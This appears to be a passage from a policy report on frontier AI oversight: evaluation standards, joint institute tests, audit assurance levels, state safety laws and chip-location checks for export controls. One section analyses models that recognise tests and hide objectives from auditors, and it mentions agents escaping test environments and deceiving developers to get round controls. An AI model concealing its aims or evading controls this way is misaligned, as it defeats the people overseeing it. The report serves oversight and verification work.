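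### Management standards and China's pass marks

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for how an organization manages AI. It covers areas such as policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and regular reviews, and a company can hire an outside body to certify that it complies. This gives customers some assurance that someone in the company is responsible for AI risks. But the standard sets no limits on a model's capabilities, so a certified company could still release a model that can break into networks.

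Chinese standards can be far more specific. In February 2024, Technical Committee 260, which also wrote the country's AI safety framework, issued a technical document on public chatbots. Reviewers use at least 1,000 test questions, and they must judge at least 90% of the model's answers acceptable for it to pass. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions on a forbidden list and no more than 5% of the questions on a permitted list. A recommended national standard based on the document took effect in November 2025. A separate, compulsory standard has governed the labeling of AI-generated content since September 2025.

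An outsider could easily check these pass marks. But the document's list of risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values", and a chatbot's answers are very weak evidence of whether an agent could attack a power company. The 90% mark also allows up to 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000. The European code covers more of the severe risks from frontier models but leaves the measurements vague, so neither would be a good model for the other without changes.

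### Speed, consensus and weak methods

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI's models went from no successes on Zero Energy to 12 successes in 12 attempts. A committee that began writing a cyber test that July and took ISO's usual three years would finish in 2029.

Writing standards by consensus lets engineers from competing companies find mistakes that a single agency would miss, and companies are more likely to use a method they helped write. But committee work takes staff time that large companies can spare more easily than small ones or civil society groups, so taking longer doesn't necessarily make the process fairer.

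A weak standard can also be worse than none. Once a test has legal weight, a developer that passes it has little reason to take a harder one, and after an accident it can argue that it did everything the standard required. The math problems from November 2024 would have made a poor standard even then, because strong models already got nearly all of them right. The three institutes knew this and chose them to practice working together.

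Standards bodies could keep a test standard current more easily by separating the parts that change slowly from the parts that change quickly. Rules on logs, repeated attempts and reporting uncertainty should last for years, so a committee can take its time over them. A technical body such as CAISI or UK AISI could replace the test networks, tools and computing limits every few months. The standard should also have an expiry date, so that an obsolete test doesn't stay in force when the committee can't agree on an update.

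### Three joint tests

The international network of institutes has tried to build agreement by testing models together. Its exercises were mainly about methods, and the members treated the models' scores as secondary.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore, Japan and UK | Singapore and UK |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Two as agents and two as judges for fraud and data leaks; two others for hacking |
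| Languages | 14 on one test, English on the others | 10 | 9, for fraud and data leaks |
| Tasks | School math, reading comprehension and a multilingual test | Up to 699 harmful or harmless requests per language, plus cyber tests | 156 fraud and data-leak tasks per language; 119 hacking puzzles |

In November 2024, Singapore's score on the math test rose from 89.9% to 96.2% after the three teams shared their code and logs. The teams had set different limits on the length of the model's answers and had extracted its final answers in different ways. About six in ten of the errors in Singapore's first result therefore came from the test setup. The three results still differed slightly, with the US at 96.4% and the UK at 94.8%.

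On the reading test, the teams deliberately used different instructions. The US team spent longer refining its prompts and asked the model to reason step by step. The model scored 82.7 out of 100 in the US team's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the UK's. It would have exceeded a threshold of 80 only in the US test.

In February 2025, Singapore ran the main tests in all ten languages, and people in each participating country checked the answers in languages they knew. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks, but on privacy English did worse than some other languages.

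The exercise also tested whether an AI model could grade the answers. This AI judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. In the most common type of disagreement, an answer began with a warning but then gave harmful help, and the AI judge accepted it because of the warning. An error rate that high could easily push the model being tested over or under a threshold.

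Translation caused problems that a single laboratory would probably have missed. Canada's reviewers pointed out that a question meant to test copyright violations, though correctly translated, was invalid because it used T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016.

In the cyber part, members agreed on their prompts before they started. This saved time reviewing the results, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

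*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) criticizes the exercise as "extractive collaboration". Kenya reviewed the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them, but it didn't choose the models, define the measures or repeat the test. The criticism is fair, although the arrangement improved a little in the next exercise, to which Kenya contributed ten of its own fraud tasks.

In July 2025, the members moved on to testing agents with simulated tools such as email and banking. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were ordinary jobs with a hidden malicious instruction or a risk of revealing private data. Seah and colleagues report average pass rates of about 46% for one agent and 23% for the other, well below the February chat scores.

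An agent could fail a task by doing something harmful, refusing a harmless job or being unable to use its tools, so these figures don't show how often agents did something harmful. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed for technical reasons. The two AI judges disagreed with people on roughly 23% and 28% of tasks.

Hidden instructions worked on the agents less often in Farsi than in English. Canada's team concluded that the agents were worse at carrying out instructions in Farsi, not safer, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. A pass rate that mixes safety with ability can therefore fall when a developer makes a model more capable.

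The UK, Australia and the EU AI Office tested two models on two sets of hacking puzzles. For about half of the puzzles in one set, the same model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Uncertainty in the results shrank over the first five attempts but hardly changed between the fifth and tenth. Making the output more random lowered one model's performance and barely affected the other's. Faults in the test machines also appeared in 13–40% of failed tasks and may have caused some of the failures.

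The November 2024 exercise is still the clearest evidence on whether different laboratories can get the same result, because three teams set up the same tests separately and published their scores side by side. It showed that laboratories can get similar scores, but only if they share code and logs. A written description of the method would probably not have been enough.

The later exercises reduced the differences mostly by agreeing on the setup in advance or having one institute run the tests. Australia and Japan repeated some of the February tests on slightly different systems, but the main results came from a single run in each language. A common setup makes scores comparable, but it can also lead every laboratory to repeat the same mistake. The network should also have two or three institutes each independently build a cyber test from the same written clause, and compare their scores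 only after they finish. This would show whether the clause is precise enough to become a standard.

### The network's first guide

After the exercises, the network began writing down what its members agreed on. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight such points from early 2026. For example, evaluators should state the purpose of a test before running it, report uncertainty, and enable others to repeat the work. The members hadn't agreed on how much to publish about dangerous capabilities, what to prioritize when money is short, or how to test a complete product instead of the model inside it.

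The network finished its first best-practice guide in July 2026, building on NIST's January draft. The guide covers automated tests, mainly those that ask a model questions. It leaves out the areas that worry governments most: safeguard tests, trials of how much a model helps novices, and problems specific to testing agents. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members plan to work on agents next.

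National interests could slow that work. The US center supports shared methods, but NIST (2026) said it would also use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests". China isn't a member of the network, though Qiao and colleagues, whose report came largely from Chinese institutions, also want countries to coordinate their safety tests so that others can compare and review the results. China and the United States both take part in ISO's committee on AI, but a shared cyber test written there would have to go through the slow process that the institutes' guide avoided.

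## Auditing developers' safety and security claims

A test standard specifies how a developer should measure its model's hacking skill. Auditors can see inside the company, so they can check whether staff followed the standard and whether managers acted on the result, which outsiders can't learn from the published score.

### What an audit adds to a test

Suppose a developer says it released a model only after its safety team had approved the filters. Evaluators with access to the model can measure how well the filters work. Auditors can also check when the safety team saw the results, who signed the approval, whether anyone objected, and whether engineers loosened the filters a week later.

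The most detailed plan for such audits is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026). Under this plan, independent auditors would verify developers' claims and compare each developer's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine a company's models, computing hardware and management.

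They cover the whole company because a correct finding about one model can still mislead people about the company's overall risk. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen:

- Auditors examine the public product but miss a riskier model that staff use internally.
- The company changes a filter, tool or setting after the audit.
- Parts that are safe separately become dangerous together, as when an agent splits a harmful job into harmless-looking steps.
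- The company protects its public interface well but stores the model itself carelessly.

Since settings change often, an audit can be out of date within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse when those conditions change. Auditors might review management once or twice a year, look again after a release or a serious incident, and use automated monitoring for anything that changes faster.

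### Four levels of assurance

The proposal grades audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL), which describes how much confidence an auditor's conclusion deserves, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with very high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | Access | What auditors could establish | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
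| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents; some interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take expert elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Some model internals; samples of training and test logs; computing records; decision records; interviews across teams | Carelessness, cherry-picked results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
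| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Everything about the models, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine any part of the company | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new ways to cheat; unknown flaws in encryption |

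At AAL-1, auditors mostly take the company's word for anything they can't test through the model's interface. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. For example, they repeat some of the company's tests, and they compare statistical "signatures" to confirm that the model they examined is the one on sale. At AAL-1, auditors might report that they found no sign in three weeks that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they could add that the company followed its own release procedure.

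Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for every frontier developer and, soon, AAL-2 for the most advanced. In January they thought only AAL-1 was achievable, but expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but called both dates uncertain. AAL-4 is meant for agreements between rivals such as the United States and China, and would depend partly on evidence from hardware about computing.

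Several coauthors work for organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, that assess AI developers and would gain from more demand for audits. The cost estimates are also rough guesses, as the proposal notes. The descriptions of what each level can miss are more useful because they show how little an AAL-1 audit can establish about a company that wants to hide something.

### Following one claim through an audit

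A developer might claim that it protects its model weights, the model's trained parameters, against a well-funded criminal group. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the company's filters. Evaluating the claim requires a standard. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organization RAND, provides one by defining five security levels according to which attackers a company can probably stop.

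| Security level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, or insiders such as a disgruntled employee |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies, in most of their routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in most of their top-priority operations |

A developer that claims to meet RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3) is claiming protection against attackers comparable to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to $1 million on one operation, and who already have good attack tools.

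Auditors would first agree with the company which models and which copies the claim covers. They could then divide it into questions like these.

| Question | Evidence to request | Possible test | What auditors take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where are the weights? | A list of every full copy, including backups and copies at cloud providers | Search storage for large files missing from the list | That the company has revealed all its storage |
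| Who can reach them? | Staff and software accounts with access, and logs of their use | Try to open the files from an ordinary employee's account | That nobody with access is working for criminals |
| Could someone copy them out? | Network plans and limits on outgoing data | Try to send out a dummy file of the same size | That chips and cloud systems work as their makers say |
| Would anyone notice? | Alarm records, past incidents and earlier security tests | Hire attackers without warning the security team | That the hired attackers are as good as real ones |

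Limits on outgoing data are easy to quantify. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. If the network allows at most 10 megabytes per second out, a thief needs about 28 hours to copy the file, and at 1 megabyte per second nearly 12 days. Auditors can test whether the security team notices a leak at that rate in time to stop it.

An AAL-1 audit could barely address these questions, because access to a model through its interface reveals almost nothing about where the company stores it. AAL-2 auditors could answer most of them but couldn't rule out that the company had hidden a copy. A standard security certificate would save them some work, but Brundage and colleagues report that outside checks on the protection of weights are much less developed than ordinary security audits.

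If all went well, the finding might read:

> From March 1 to May 28, we examined the three sites that the company says hold full copies of the model. Ten hired attackers spent eight weeks trying to copy a dummy file the same size as the model, but failed. We found two accounts with unnecessary access, and the company has closed them. We conclude with moderate assurance (AAL-2) that protection at these sites met SL3 on May 28. We relied on the company's list of copies and did not examine its hardware suppliers.

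This is a much narrower statement than "our weights are secure", and a reader can see how it might be wrong. The date also matters, because RAND set its levels before AI agents could do much hacking. Judging by UK AISI's Zero Energy test, a criminal group with $1 million can now attempt far more than it could in 2024. Auditors should give their hired attackers current AI tools, and a company that met SL3 last year should not assume that it still does.

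### What companies promise in their safety frameworks

An auditor can check a promise only if it is specific. Most leading developers have published a safety framework, a policy on how they will identify and reduce catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies for SaferAI, a research organization that also rates developers.

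The assessment used 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each company scored between 0% (no mention) and 100% (the highest standard) on each criterion. A firm commitment scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". The last column below shows what a company would score if it matched the highest-scoring of the 12 companies on each criterion.

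| Area | Median | Highest score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analyzing risks and setting limits | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Management and oversight | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The gap is widest in management and oversight, where companies could copy each other. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and most had no executive in charge of risk. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Companies used words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Nearly all scored close to zero on looking for kinds of risk not yet identified.

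The percentages deserve less weight than these gaps. SaferAI judged the companies against a model framework whose lead author also worked on the scoring. The paper discloses that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third with 24%. Rankings also depend heavily on what the scorers count. Meta finished one point ahead of Google DeepMind in SaferAI's scoring, but AI Lab Watch, which also considered the companies' other safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

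Stelling and colleagues also scored what companies wrote, without checking whether the policies were good or whether the companies followed them. For example, xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. Some scores are also out of date because Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026. But the scorers published the quotation and reasoning behind each of their 780 judgments, so readers can check them.

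Vague wording is the more lasting problem. If a company commits to pausing development "as appropriate", an auditor can't conclude that the company broke that commitment by continuing.

### The state laws

Three states have partly filled the gap that the federal Action Plan left in independent assurance. Their laws cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and put most duties on those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

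| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but January 1, 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Large developers must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
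| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |

New York originally set its penalties ten times higher, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three laws together amount to a national standard in practice, because frontier developers operate in all three states. Congress could still undo this by passing one of the federal bills that would override state laws.

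The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to publish a framework covering ten subjects, including the thresholds they use, their safeguards, their use of outside testers, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. About every three months, they must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They can redact trade secrets and security details, but must explain why and keep the full text for five years.

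All three states can fine a developer for breaking its own framework. This makes voluntary promises legally enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise little. New York's lawmakers partly guarded against this by requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. A $1 million fine is only 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that qualifies as large, so the embarrassment of being fined would probably matter more than the money.

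**What counts as an incident.** The deadlines are short, but New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" narrowly. It includes:

- access to or theft of model weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to bring this out, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

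If criminals stole a frontier model's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer might not have to report the theft. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have to report the agents that got out of their test environments in 2026 only if the agents had deceived them in the way the law describes. Regulators therefore might not hear about the near misses they could learn most from. They could fix this fairly easily by requiring developers to report any confirmed theft of weights.

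Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before final passage would bar the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. The developer would pay for the audit but couldn't make payment depend on the result. Auditors would see all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, though the developer could make them read the materials on its premises and restrict note-taking.

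The auditors' report describes the developer's internal controls, the methods used, any material departures from the law's requirements and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

These audits have two weaknesses. Auditors check whether a developer has followed its framework and met its other duties, not whether the framework is strict enough, so a company that promised little could pass easily. The same version of the bill would also give the state a redacted report, whereas Brundage and colleagues think some regulators should see all of it. A regulator who can't read the most sensitive findings will struggle to judge whether the auditor did a good job.

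### Can auditors verify what a model hides?

The main objection to these audits is that auditors may be unable to check the claims that matter most. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that observing a model's behavior can show that it has an ability, but not that it lacks a hidden objective. A model that conceals an objective during a test gives the same answers as a model without one. Concealment is easier for a model that can tell it is being tested.

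If a model can recognize tests and hide its objectives during them, a clean result gives an auditor little evidence that it has no hidden objective. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden objective, these models hide it in 95% of audits, and models without one always pass. A clean result would lower the chance that a model has a hidden objective only from 10% to about 9.5%. Running more tests of the same kind wouldn't help much if the model recognized them all.

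Seth and Sankarapu compared the access that 21 laws, guidelines and other governance documents seem to assume with the access outside evaluators usually get. They studied seven cases most closely, and evaluators could not check every kind of claim in any of them. They put California's law in their worst category. Singapore's AI Verify program fared best because many of its tests concern narrow, measurable properties such as bias. The ratings involve judgment, and the researchers checked only four of the 21 documents against the original legal text.

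They probably overstate what the laws require. The New York and Illinois laws require a developer to assess risks, publish summaries and avoid misleading statements, but not to prove that a model has no hidden objective. An Illinois auditor could therefore complete the audit without determining whether the model has one. The public may well take "passed its audit" to mean "safe", so the auditor should state plainly in the report that nobody has established whether the model has a hidden objective.

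The objection also doesn't apply to much of an audit. A model's answers in a test don't affect whether criminals could steal its weights or whether managers ignored a warning.

Some researchers argue that careful testing, combined with a structured argument for why a system is safe, works well enough in aviation and medicine. Seth and Sankarapu accept this for narrow claims but find the comparison weak for hidden objectives, because engineers know much more about how an aircraft can fail than about how an AI system can, and physics limits what an aircraft can do.

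**Controls on use.** Developers can also limit what a model can do even if its aims are bad, for example by blocking its internet access and having a person approve each change it makes to important software. Seth and Sankarapu object that such controls don't show whether the model can be trusted. That is true, but controls may be the better thing for an auditor to assess, because they leave logs and auditors can try to get around them. Auditors would have to check the controls regularly, because they protect people only while staff keep them in place.

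**Access to model internals.** Seth and Sankarapu propose looking inside the model. They cite a study in which a linear probe, a simple statistical test of a model's internal activity, caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If a probe were as accurate at detecting models with hidden objectives, a clean result in the example above would cut the chance of a hidden objective from 10% to about 0.6%. But a model trained to hide its aims might also learn to fool the probe, and nobody knows whether results from staged deception apply to real deception.

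They therefore propose a voluntary pilot that combines three kinds of evidence:

1. A probe detects whether a prompt concerns the behavior in question, such as refusing to help with a biological weapon. Given one prompt that does and one that doesn't, it should rank the right one higher at least 95% of the time.
2. Researchers alter parts of the model to find which ones produce the refusals. The refusal rate has to fall substantially when they do.
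3. A comparison of the model before and after safety training shows whether the training created those parts.

Developers worry that auditors with this much access could leak the weights. In the pilot, the auditors would run their checks inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a chip that keeps the weights hidden from them. They would have a fixed amount of computing, such as one day on a single high-end chip, and would publish the outcome even if they couldn't reproduce the company's results.

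Enclaves can already handle the simpler checks on models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, but not the full set of checks on models above about 400 billion. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and UK AISI have also tried an enclave for evaluations, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. The method is therefore not ready for the models that worry governments most.

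The pilot is also limited to claims that auditors can check on a set of examples, such as that a model refuses weapons requests, so it wouldn't directly test for hidden objectives. It would still be worth running, because auditors need practice with model internals and companies need evidence that enclaves protect their secrets. Until such methods work on frontier models, auditors should rely mainly on controls they can test, and lawmakers should avoid asking them to certify a model's objectives.

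### Who pays and accredits auditors

Developers and charities currently fund most outside assessments. An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient with a client, even if its fee doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could fund assessments instead, but they found little evidence about which would work best.

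A levy seems the most practical choice for a state. From January 2027, New York and Illinois will charge large developers a share of the cost of running their laws. They could collect audit fees in the same way and assign the auditors themselves. A $1 million audit would cost about 0.2% of revenue for a developer that only just qualifies as large. The audit would also cost about as much as the maximum Illinois fine for a first violation, so a developer could skip its first audit and be no worse off financially.

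In other fields, an auditor's independence usually comes into question when one client provides more than 10–15% of its fees. An AI auditor that charged $1 million for an audit would need about $7–10 million in total fees to stay within those limits. That would be hard for the small nonprofits that do much of this work. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI.

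Nobody yet accredits these auditors. The Illinois bill called for "demonstrated competence" and generally accepted auditing standards, but detailed standards for auditing frontier AI don't exist. In December 2025, eight organizations, including METR and RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum to develop shared ones. Its first standard covers matters such as independence, access and conflicts of interest. The forum can write sensible rules, but as an industry group it will find it awkward to expel its own members.

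Brundage and colleagues want a body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created to oversee financial auditors after the Enron scandal. The new body would be a nonprofit that could pay more than a government agency, but a government would approve its standards. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation and would repeat some audits to check their quality. CAISSI could do part of this work if Congress passed something like the draft Great American AI Act, which would have CAISSI license auditors. Illinois shouldn't wait for that, because its first audits are due in 2028.

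Governments can't leave everything to private auditors, however good they are. Only public authorities can decide how much risk is acceptable, compel a company to open its records and punish it for lying. They can also protect employees who report problems, and honest auditors whom a company might sue over an unfavorable report. Private auditors can hire people to imitate a criminal gang's attacks, but they don't know the best methods of foreign intelligence services. To check a company's claim that it meets SL4 or SL5, a government would have to lend auditors its own hackers, or at least tell a few people with security clearances what to test for.

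## Verifying where chips are and what they compute

Auditors can check a developer's records if the developer opens them voluntarily or the law requires it. Governments don't have that access when they want to know whether smugglers have moved American chips to China, or whether another state is secretly training a model it promised not to train. They need evidence that the other side would find hard to fake, and most proposals involve collecting it from the chips and the data centers that house them.

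### Export controls and agreements between states

US export controls limit which countries and companies can get the most advanced AI chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to find out whether buyers have kept their chips where they said they would and who is using them. An agreement between countries to limit or slow AI development would require far more checking.

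| Question | Export controls | Agreement to limit AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Are the chips where their owner says? | The main question | Needed for every large data center, including those with chips a state made itself |
| Who is using them? | Needed, because a banned company can buy through a front company | Less important if the limits apply to everyone |
| What are they computing? | Needed only to rule out banned uses | The main question |
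| Do the resulting models meet agreed rules? | Not needed | Needed if, say, a model has to pass a weapons test before wide release |
| Are there hidden data centers? | BIS can start from sales records and look for missing chips | Needed, because one large hidden site could defeat the agreement |

The right-hand column roughly follows *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study. It separates the uses of computing that a state declares, which others can check for honesty, from undeclared uses, which others first have to find.

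Software is much harder to track than chips. Someone can copy a trained model onto a few hard drives and carry it across a border, leaving the original in place. Advanced chips come from a small number of designers and factories, and each contains a unique cryptographic key. Each also uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, so 100,000 chips need 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. A site that size is hard to hide from satellites or the local power company. But 1,000 chips need only 1.4 megawatts and could fit in an ordinary warehouse, so Baker and colleagues limit their study to projects that use thousands of chips for months.

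### Locating a chip by signal delay

The Action Plan told agencies to explore location features for chips. The leading candidate is a timing check. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with its secret key, which proves which chip is answering. The server measures how long the reply took, and measurements from several servers can be combined to narrow down the chip's location.

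A signal travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber. If it takes *t* milliseconds to go from the server to the chip and back, the chip is at most 100*t* km of cable from the server. A 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip within about 1,000 km.

Whether that is close enough depends on how far the server is from China. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can't be in China, because even the southern island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away. But Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China. BIS would need many landmark servers near the borders that matter most.

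Delay can only make a chip look farther away than it is. If 4 of the 10 milliseconds come from slow equipment, the chip is within 600 km, and the 1,000 km limit is still correct. A smuggler who adds delay can hide a chip's true position but can't make a chip in China appear to be in Singapore. A sensible rule would therefore require a fast reply from the approved site and treat a slow reply as a reason to investigate.

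The rule also has to allow for the indirect routes that internet traffic often takes, and a smuggler could exploit that allowance. If an approved data center is 500 km from the landmark, the minimum round trip is 5 milliseconds, but BIS might accept 15 so that honest owners don't keep failing. A smuggler with a private, direct fiber line could then pass the check from up to 1,500 km away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes this kind of evasion and suggests registering each chip at a particular site and placing landmarks more densely. Some radio links also carry signals about 1.5 times as fast as fiber, so a cautious checker would use a larger distance limit.

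A more serious attack would be to steal the chip's key. A smuggler could put the key on a computer next to the landmark server and answer every message from there, while the real chip worked in China. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) therefore recommends stronger physical protection for the key. Researchers are also studying ways to recognize a particular chip, as in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026). An attacker could also take over a landmark server and falsify its measurements.

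Even a perfect location check can't show who owns a chip, what it is computing, or whether a company in China is renting it over the internet. The check also doesn't work while the chip is in a box or a warehouse, so BIS might not learn of a theft in transit until the chip failed to appear at its destination.

The method is fairly cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware (the chip's built-in software) would cost under $1 million and running the landmark servers would cost $2.5–12.5 million a year. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies for the method, says it can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km). A signal takes about 0.8 milliseconds to travel that distance and back, so this accuracy would require a nearby server and a direct connection.

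Satellite navigation could locate chips more precisely, but people can fake ordinary GPS signals. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points to newer satellite services, such as Galileo's authenticated signal, that may be harder to fake.

### Finding chips that have gone missing

BIS could also send inspectors to check chips in person. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the men fooled inspectors with non-working replicas of servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, after the real ones had gone to China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from the data center's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that the company being inspected should name its representatives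 before a visit, and that inspectors should check their credentials on arrival and test whether the equipment runs. A message signed by a powered-on chip would be better evidence than a serial-number sticker.

Inspecting a site by live video costs less than visiting it, but AI can now generate a convincing fake feed. An inspector can make faking harder by asking staff to do something unexpected, such as open a particular rack or hold up a code.

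Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS pick chips at random by serial number and give the owner 24–48 hours to ship them to a US embassy, consulate or trade office. If a buyer had smuggled 1,000 of its 10,000 chips to China, a request for 30 chips would have a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one smuggled chip. If the buyer had smuggled only 100, BIS would have to request about 300 chips for a similar chance.

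They expect little disruption, because data centers already replace failed chips. In a study they cite, about 0.45% of Nvidia chips needed replacing each year, or 45 in a data center with 10,000. A request for 30 chips would therefore be tolerable, but 300 would be nearly seven times the normal yearly number. This makes the method better at exposing large-scale smuggling than small thefts. It also depends on a central registry of chips and their owners, which BIS would first have to create.

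Grunewald works at IAPS, which has promoted chip location checks since 2024. That may help explain why the study rates the checks favorably, but the study also describes in detail how smugglers could defeat them.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

Senator Tom Cotton and a bipartisan group in the House introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on March 26, 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment made the issue more urgent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

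Congressional leaders have since attached language from the Act to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on December 3 (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on December 8. The next day, the House was preparing to vote, possibly that week (The News International, 2026, *US defense bill proposes new AI chip export curbs on China*).

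The Act might not lead to delay-based checks. Under the version the committee approved in March, the Commerce Secretary would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The Secretary could instead choose periodic inspections or let companies certify that they still control their chips. Certification is the weakest option because it relies on the claims the government is supposed to verify.

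*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a short critique by a blogger without legal training, points out two other weaknesses in that version. "Periodic" inspections don't have to be unannounced, so a smuggler could prepare for them. Commerce would also have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them. If the Act became law this month with those deadlines, stronger protections might not be compulsory until December 2030. Rehman also objects that Commerce could choose whether to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. Congress should require that record because it would make most of the other checks more useful.

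Industry and lawmakers disagree about whether the technology is ready. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia representatives working with him on the technical questions had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Nvidia never put this in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment.

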